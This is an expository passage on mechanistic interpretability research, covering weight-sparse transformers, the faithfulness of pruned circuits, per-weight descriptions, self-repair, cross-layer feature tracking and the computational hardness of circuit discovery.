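In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and reduced the number of connections directly by forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network, which has almost no zero weights, and lowered the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

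A network this sparse can't easily spread a feature over hundreds of neurons, because each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Sparsity also gives those coordinates a meaning they usually lack, because rotating the residual stream would generally make zero weights nonzero.

The models are much wider than ordinary ones with the same number of nonzero weights, which gives them more dimensions for representing features. Gao and colleagues also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero, and added one dense table of how often each token follows another. This table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

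### Finding the circuit for a task

To compare sparse and dense models, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it decides whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task.

Here a node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or one coordinate that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The pruning method gives every node an adjustable number and, if that number is negative, switches the node off by fixing it at its average activation on ordinary training text. It adjusts these numbers to reduce both the loss on the task and the count of nodes still on. The model's weights don't change. The same nodes stay on for every prompt and position, so the result describes a whole task, whereas an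 attribution graph describes one prompt.

Gao and colleagues stopped at a loss of 0.15, roughly that of a model that gives the right token a probability of 86%. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent, since any two nodes that can connect in a dense model almost always do. The circuits were also necessary, because switching off only their nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

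Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both.

### Closing a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues could describe all of it:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
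2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second neuron's signal as a value. Its query is nearly constant, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the positive or negative value to the last position, where it raises the score of the matching closing mark.

This description is much more detailed than that of the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, where each edge carries 768 numbers. It also explains why the head attends to the opening mark, something the first attribution graphs left out. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore thought someone might be able to find the circuit from the weights without knowing the task in advance. On ordinary code, though, only some of the circuit's nodes have a single clear meaning.

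### A counter that fails on long lists

In another task, the model must end a list of numbers with one closing bracket, or two if the list is inside another list. A simplified version of the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention head detects opening brackets but attends almost equally to every token, so it calculates the average number of opening brackets per token. If this average is high enough, a later head attends to the list and promotes two closing brackets. Otherwise, it attends to a built-in "sink" that contributes nothing.

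An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give a signal of 0.1, and one gives 0.05. Two among 80 tokens give only 0.025, so a long nested list can give a weaker signal than a short flat one.

The researchers predicted two kinds of error from this. Adding extra opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should make the model close the list with two brackets, and it did. Making a nested list very long should make the model close it with only one, and this also happened, even in the full model before pruning. Dense models of similar ability made the second error too. They may use a similar average, but they could also struggle with long lists for other reasons.

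These predictions are better evidence than the small size of the circuit, because nobody chose the circuit's nodes to reproduce the errors. But the simple description leaves out a lot. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components the researchers left out have another 1,217 edges. The researchers also merged some nodes that seemed to do the same job. They doubted that anyone could have traced this circuit without starting from the task.

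A third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. One head copies the variable's name to the position of its value, and a later head uses the name to find that position, much as an induction head finds the token that followed an earlier word. The researchers picked all three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

### Bridges to ordinary models

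A sparse model is only a substitute for the dense models people use, so Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model and added small networks, called bridges, before each attention and MLP layer to translate activations between the two models in both directions. During training, they also ran inputs through the first part of one model, across a bridge, and through the rest of the other, adjusting the sparse model so that the resulting predictions matched the dense model's. They used only runs that crossed once, because models with many layers can be combined in too many ways to train on them all.

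They then changed a single coordinate in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. Changing the coordinate for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to end double-quoted text with a single mark. Changing a coordinate that marks lines needing a colon had a weaker effect in the dense model. These results show that a readable coordinate can correspond to a useful direction in an ordinary network, but not that the dense model computes that direction through the same connections.

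Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software would help, but they don't expect sparse models to catch up, because chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, features were still spread over several nodes that had other uses. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for the same patterns of connection in larger models. They also hope to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception.

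### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026, Drori, a researcher on a fellowship programme at Anthropic, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. He used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two people, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. On the first two, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, with size now counted in nodes. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori found several signs that the circuits did not match what the models were doing, although the circuits looked easy to interpret.

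He first tested the pruning method on a nonsense task: following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder than the ordinary pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes, but there was no reason for the model to have learned it at all. Pruning can create a behaviour as well as uncover one, because there are thousands of nodes to choose from when deciding which to switch off.

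In the pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit kept no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes were active only on names, so the other words added almost nothing to the average. Someone reading this circuit would miss how the full model finds the name.

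Pruning changed the role of some other nodes. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another seemed to distinguish questions from statements only after pruning. In both cases, an interpretation based on the pruned model's activations would be wrong about the original model.

The two-person task shows how this affects predictions. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", because it refers to Leo. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, where two different rules give the right answer:

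| First name | Second name | Correct word | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it must mostly match the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the circuits from those runs got almost every same-gender sentence wrong, which means they used the other rule.

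### How normalisation hides what is missing

Part of the problem comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose that 20 nodes each add 0.2 in the direction of the correct word and the stream has a size of 10. After normalisation, the signal for that word is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. If pruning leaves two of these nodes and the stream shrinks to a size of 1, the signal is 0.4 ÷ 1 = 0.4, the same as before. The pruned circuit therefore appears to work as well as the full network with a tenth of the nodes.

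Drori tested this by fixing the normalisation factors at their values from the full model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. So normalisation explains some of the small circuits, but correcting for it isn't enough to make them faithful.

Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used their average activations. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although the circuit for matching a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. His examples therefore don't prove that the original circuits have the same faults. Gao and colleagues had said that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which a circuit must still work when each irrelevant node is set to any value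 it normally takes. Drori's criticism applies less to the bracket counter because it predicted errors in the full model.

He concluded that the pruning method is flawed but that sparse training may still be a good idea. The comparison with dense models depends on pruning, so someone would need to repeat it with a better method to know how much smaller the sparse circuits are. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that switching off everything outside a circuit at once lets errors cancel. The researcher suggested instead removing random subsets of the other nodes, or subsets chosen to do damage, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with parameter components. The researcher also suggested applying each choice of nodes to a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise the search could exploit noise on a single prompt and reject a correct circuit.

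### Describing one weight at a time

A way to avoid pruning altogether is to ask what each weight does on ordinary text. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried this on Gao and colleagues' model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70M, which is also dense. They looked for a short description of when each nonzero weight matters:

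1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model, with eight tokens on either side, and ask for a small Python function that recognises them. Collect about 100 attempts.
3. Test each function by restoring the weight only where the function says it matters, then only everywhere else.

If L₀ is the original loss, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss when the weight is restored only where the function applies, then

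recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight restored everywhere the function does not apply. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. Restoring it where the function applies leaves a rise of 1, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 8, so the inverse is 0.2. The final score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function applies to no more than half of the text. Without that limit, a function that always returns "yes" would get a perfect score.

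Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested the chosen functions on new text. For the strictest result, a weight had to pass reliably on average over ten separate samples:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
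| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. According to the paper's abstract, 12% to 31% of the weights have one short adequate description, which is higher than the strictest results for the two sparse models. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. By the strictest measure, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights is more than six times the dense model's.

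Weights with a large effect on the loss were easier to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of these weights passed reliably. The dense models had very few weights with a large effect, as one might expect when computation is spread over many more connections.

### What a neuron's weights add to its label

One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters on the words "import" and "from", and a function that checks for those words recovers its whole effect. A neuron in the same model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have different descriptions, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

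One neuron in Drori's sparse model has several positive weights that excite it on verbs for speaking, such as "whispered" and "announced". Three negative weights inhibit it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops. The neuron's activation is the sum of all these effects, so labelling it a detector of speaking verbs would not show how the network separates speaking from thinking. The researchers described only 20 of the neuron's 86 input weights, because the other 66 had effects too small to measure.

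The results also depend on what kind of description the method allows. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, since a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a quotation. The score rose to 0.83 when the function could also use tokens up to eight positions back. Most functions were simple tests of one or two tokens, so weights that depend on the meaning of a sentence would probably fail even if someone could explain them. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four networks ranked in the same order.

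The choice of text may also matter for Gao and colleagues' model. Its training data was not public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used ordinary Python code. Neuronpedia found that such code often contains words the model was never trained on, and simplified its own examples to get readable results. The true share of interpretable weights in the model could be higher than measured.

These descriptions show when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation. For example, the function for "import" and "from" identifies where the weight is needed, but someone would still have to trace the neuron's other inputs and its output weights to learn what the network does with those words.

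## What many hidden layers add to the difficulty

Researchers can multiply out a whole two-layer attention-only model, or describe single weights in a sparse model, but large language models have dozens of layers. With more layers, information can take many more routes, and many more pairs of features might be connected. Each connection also depends on more of the input, small errors can build up, and later parts of the network can offset the effect of whatever a researcher removes.

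### Counting routes and pairs

Path expansion treats a transformer's output as a sum over routes through its attention heads. At each attention layer, a route passes through one of the heads or skips the layer along the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so there are 13 choices at each layer. Two layers have 13² = 169 routes, and all 12 have

13¹² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³

before anyone counts the MLP layers. About 77% of these routes pass through at least 11 heads, but the long ones may matter little. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, cite earlier experiments on image networks with skip connections, in which most of the effective paths were short. A researcher still has to find out which short routes matter.

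Measuring one direct connection also gets harder, because the researcher has to subtract any influence that travels through the features in between. David Udell, who tried to trace features through GPT-2 small, points out that one feature in between adds one indirect route and two add three. In general, n features in successive layers add 2ⁿ − 1. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, so 22 lie between the first and the last. Even with a single feature in each, there are more than four million indirect routes.

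The number of possible connections is another problem. A dictionary of 10 million features, the size of the largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model, has 10⁷ × 10⁷ = 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. A feature can only feed later layers, which rules out slightly more than half of the pairs if the features are spread evenly. Checking the rest at one pair per second would take about 1.5 million years. Depth adds to the problem because the number of pairs of layers grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, from 1 in a two-layer model to 325 in a 26-layer one.

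On an average token, though, only 88 of those 10 million features were active, so there were at most 3,828 pairs of active features. This is a large part of why explaining one prompt at a time is appealing.

### Weights that hold only nearby

In a ReLU network, everything is linear once it is clear which units are on. For a network with two hidden layers, the output is

y = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + a constant

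where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The inputs that switch on the same units form a region, and the product of the matrices is correct only within that region.

A small example shows how quickly the regions can multiply. Suppose that each layer turns a number x between 0 and 1 into

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

This function rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. If the output of one such layer feeds another, there are four regions:

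| x | Slope of first layer | Slope of second layer | Overall slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ¼ to ½ | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| ½ to ¾ | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| ¾ to 1 | −2 | 2 | −4 |

Ignoring the ReLUs would give a slope of 2 − 4 = −2 for each layer and 4 overall, which has the wrong sign for half of the inputs. Twelve of these layers have only 24 ReLU units but 4,096 regions, whereas one layer of 24 units with a single input has at most 25. This design is extreme, and trained networks don't necessarily divide their inputs into so many regions. In models with smooth functions instead of ReLUs, the slope still changes, but gradually rather than at a sharp boundary.

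Normalisation makes every feature depend on the others, even where no weight connects them, because they share one scaling factor. GPT-2 small normalises the residual stream 25 times between input and output, and the factor at each step depends on everything earlier layers have added to the stream.

### Errors over 26 layers

Methods that replace a layer with something more readable lose part of its output. If each of 26 replaced layers kept 95% of the signal and the losses multiplied, the share left at the end would be

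0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.26

or 26%. But transformer layers add to the residual stream, so an error in one layer doesn't shrink what the other layers have written. Suppose that 26 layers write vectors of equal length in perpendicular directions, and each replacement misses 5% of its layer's variance. If the errors are also perpendicular, the total error is still 5%. If they all point the same way, their combined length is 26 × √0.05 ≈ 5.8, compared with √26 ≈ 5.1 for the whole signal, so the error is larger than the signal. Later layers may ignore the directions that contain errors, or they may respond to a slightly wrong input by attending to the wrong word.

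Bushnaq and colleagues describe three tests that help separate these effects. The first replaces a single layer. The second replaces every layer but gives each replacement the input it would have had in the original model. The third also replaces every layer, but lets errors pass from one layer to the next. A perfect replacement would do about equally well on all three, and a gap between the second and third shows how much harm the accumulated errors do.

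The 95% figure is optimistic for some models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that transcoders for image models typically explained 89% to 95% of the variance, averaged over layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) found that every replacement layer in a chess-playing transformer explained more than 60% of the variance, and that the replacements for attention did worse in the middle layers.

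Still, whole replacement models often match the originals better than multiplying the losses across layers predicts. The transcoder for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%, which would leave 11% of the signal if the losses multiplied over 18 layers, but the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a deliberately difficult set of prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator, without correcting for errors, and got qualitatively the same images on 512 prompts, even though the generator runs four times for each image. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. That test used prompts from the paper's own memory tasks, so the result may not hold for ordinary text.

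Some errors in reproducing a model's layers hardly affect its output. Shabalin and Piotrowski added terms to a replacement built from a model's own neurons. With these terms, the replacement reproduced each layer more accurately, but the model's predictions came no closer to the original ones. Reconstruction error is therefore an imperfect measure of how well a replacement preserves the model's predictions.

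### An attempt to explain GPT-2 small

Udell's project tested whether edges between features can explain why a model predicts a particular word. He and his collaborators reimplemented Marks and colleagues' gradient method for GPT-2 small. They kept the highest-scoring sparse autoencoder features in every attention layer, MLP layer and residual stream, and estimated the edges between them. They argued that if a circuit explains a prediction, the last feature before the output should make sense, and each step back should add to the explanation.

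They tried five prompts:

| Prompt | Model's top next token | What the strongest final feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" (82%) | closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" (81%) | various surnames of people named Michael |
| "Make America Great" | "Again" (95%) | capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" (6%) | "question" |
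| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" (9%) | code |

Only the features for the parenthesis and for "question" predicted the right token, and the edges into them were uninformative. In each case, the strongest upstream features included two with no clear meaning and one that promoted casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear ones appeared in both graphs.

Udell concluded that descriptions of one layer at a time can't be combined into a full explanation, and that features need to span several layers, as they do in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. The failure is informative because the group was trying to explain ordinary predictions rather than a task chosen to suit the method. But five prompts is a small sample, and the result for "Michael" is partly right. The comparison with Anthropic also doesn't isolate the effect of spanning layers, because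 Anthropic studied different models, used features that imitate MLP layers, and grouped related features by hand. Udell's graphs had to account for the whole prediction, whereas Marks and colleagues had compared pairs of prompts that differed in one detail, which removes much of the computation common to both.

### Repair after damage

When a component is removed from a deep network, any of the later layers may compensate for it. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit were an early example. McGrath and colleagues studied the effect more broadly in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace those cut off.

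Researchers have compared each attention layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top answer with the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output from another prompt. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines self-repair as the difference between these effects. For example, if an attention head contributes 0.5 to an answer's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3.

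In the middle layers, later components made up for about 70% of the loss, so an attention layer that directly contributed 1.0 would appear to be worth only about 0.3. The recovery came from another attention layer, which contributed more, and from late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score but lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup heads, but this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. It was unclear why a network would learn to withstand damage that never occurs in normal use.

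Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no repair takes place. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. Instead of just removing that signal, the researchers varied its strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later unit supported the correct verdict, and found that it roughly followed

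E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the support that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed number for each unit. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. With the normal signal, the unit's support is −1.5, so it counts against the verdict. Removing the signal raises the support to 0.5. The unit appears to compensate for the missing signal, but it follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight.

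Of the 81 later units the researchers tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines they fitted at three strengths predicted the effects at new strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, all seven indirect-object heads that followed the rule were also counterweights. The 81 units aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose ones whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The straight line also fails once the opposite signal gets stronger than normal.

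The most useful finding for studying connections is that the weights partly predict the size of γ. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the direction the main neurons write in tended to have a larger γ, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This alignment doesn't give the sign of γ, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a unit that passes the signal on. It also predicts a unit's ordinary effect about as well as it predicts γ.

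Other recent evidence suggests that the counterweights researchers have identified explain only part of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from GPT-2 XL and measured what compensated for the loss. Later components restored 0.97 logits in total. Heads that had been suppressing the answer accounted for 0.32, other components for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14. Some of those other components may also be counterweights, but confirming this would require measuring their response at several strengths.

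### Following a feature from layer to layer

Researchers could shorten their explanations if they knew when a feature in one layer is the same as a feature in the next. Udell had earlier seen features in GPT-2 small, which he called causal threads, that carried their meaning forward through the residual stream. On the input "Copyright (C", one thread promoted words that begin with C, one tracked the open parenthesis and one promoted completions of acronyms. Removing threads with a clear meaning changed the output in sensible ways.

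Separately trained autoencoders don't label which features match across layers. One way to find these matches is to multiply the decoder vectors in one layer by the encoder vectors in the next. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) points out that this product leaves out the biases and the rule that selects which features stay active, so it measures only a potential connection.

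They instead train the features in one layer to predict those in the next:

1. Turn the residual stream at one layer into at most 32 active features.
2. Use these to predict the residual stream at the next layer.
3. Turn that prediction into features with the next layer's encoder.
4. Adjust the first layer's features so that the result matches the next layer's actual features.

Training starts at the last layer, where the features have to reproduce the model's output, and works back towards the input. In eight language models, features in neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than they did with the seven alternatives. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the training directly rewards this correspondence, so they rely more on experiments that remove features or use them for steering.

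Stronger correspondence could be misleading. The method predicts each position's features from that position alone, but attention brings in information from other positions. Training may therefore favour features that carry over unchanged and neglect those a layer newly computes, which are often the ones researchers want to explain.

### Some searches are hard for any method

Better techniques may not remove every obstacle. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the search for a circuit are computationally hard. One version asks whether all but at most u neurons can be removed from an MLP without changing its output on a particular input. Checking a proposed set of neurons takes only one run, but finding one is much harder because even 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible subsets.

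The problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that always solved it quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Finding a global circuit, which has to match the network on every input, is even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit can require trying an enormous number of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail elsewhere.

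Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in networks with few layers, so depth is not the cause of the difficulty, though extra layers give a search more neurons to consider. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general, because under the usual assumptions no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest one. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons that changes the output when removed, or one that does so when patched.

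By contrast, it is easy to find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. So in this formal sense, finding out what a neuron responds to can be much easier than finding the smallest circuit that uses it.

It is also easy to do a less ambitious search, for a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. A researcher can remove neurons in a fixed order until the output changes. The set just before the change still works and needs the neuron that was removed next, but the rest of the set may contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which also removes parts one at a time, is suited to finding circuits of this kind and is unlikely to find the smallest ones reliably.

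These proofs concern the worst case. A trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easy to find, much as programs for solving logic puzzles often succeed on problems that are hard in theory. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. The proofs imply that no fast search works for all networks, unless a great many problems are easier than they appear, but good explanations of particular networks may still be possible.

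### Several correct explanations

Even a perfect search might not give a single answer. Suppose a computation takes 12 steps, one in each layer, and either of two interchangeable parts can do each step. Then 2¹² = 4,096 circuits of the same size all work, and testing for sufficiency or size gives no reason to choose one over another.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found many perfect subnetworks in a tiny XOR network, and it found the same ambiguity when starting from a possible algorithm instead of a circuit. This approach looks for parts of the network that correspond to the algorithm's steps, then tests the match by swapping internal values between inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Several different algorithms passed with a perfect score, and a single algorithm could match several different parts of the network equally well.

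The result shows that perfect scores on these tests don't establish a unique mechanism, but the network was too small to show how many explanations a large model has. People who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but those checking whether a model reached an answer by a dangerous route do, because a harmless explanation might score just as well as the true one. Stricter tests, such as removing many combinations of the remaining parts, can eliminate some of the competing explanations.

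A slightly different threshold can also produce a different circuit, which adds to the number of candidates. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) partly avoids this by giving every edge a score instead of deciding whether to include it. This keeps more information, but researchers then have to interpret every edge.

### How far each method has reached

The table lists some of the most complete or largest applications of the main methods. A local account may cover one prompt or task.

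| Method | Model | Layers | Part covered | Local or global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights between neurons | InceptionV1 | 5 in the curve circuit | about 50,000 parameters | global |
| Multiplying matrices | attention-only transformer | 2 | all heads; the model has no MLPs | global weights, local attention |
| Multiplying matrices and fitting formulas | modular-addition network | 1 | 433 of 512 neurons and the matrices around them | global |
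| Path patching | GPT-2 small | 12 | 26 of 144 heads | local, one task |
| Edge Pruning | CodeLlama-13B | 40 | 0.03% of edges, mostly uninterpreted | local, one task |
| Autoencoder feature circuits | Pythia-70M | 6 | 86 nodes for one type of sentence | local, one task |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | not public | useful on about a quarter of prompts tried | local, one prompt |
| Scoring virtual weights | tiny language model | 1 | all 331 million weights scored, few interpreted | global, averaged over text |
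| VPD | small language model | 4 | all 24 attention and MLP matrices | global parts, local graphs |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small | 12 | all 72 matrices split, one circuit examined | local, one task |
| Bilinear layers | digit classifier | 1 | the whole layer | global |
| Weight-sparse training | Python-code transformer | 2 in the quotation circuit | 12 nodes and 9 edges | local, one task |

The coverage entries measure different things. Splitting a matrix into parts achieves much less than explaining what the parts do together, and a circuit with a small share of the edges may account for most of one behaviour. Even so, the accounts that are both global and nearly complete come from one-layer networks with narrow tasks.
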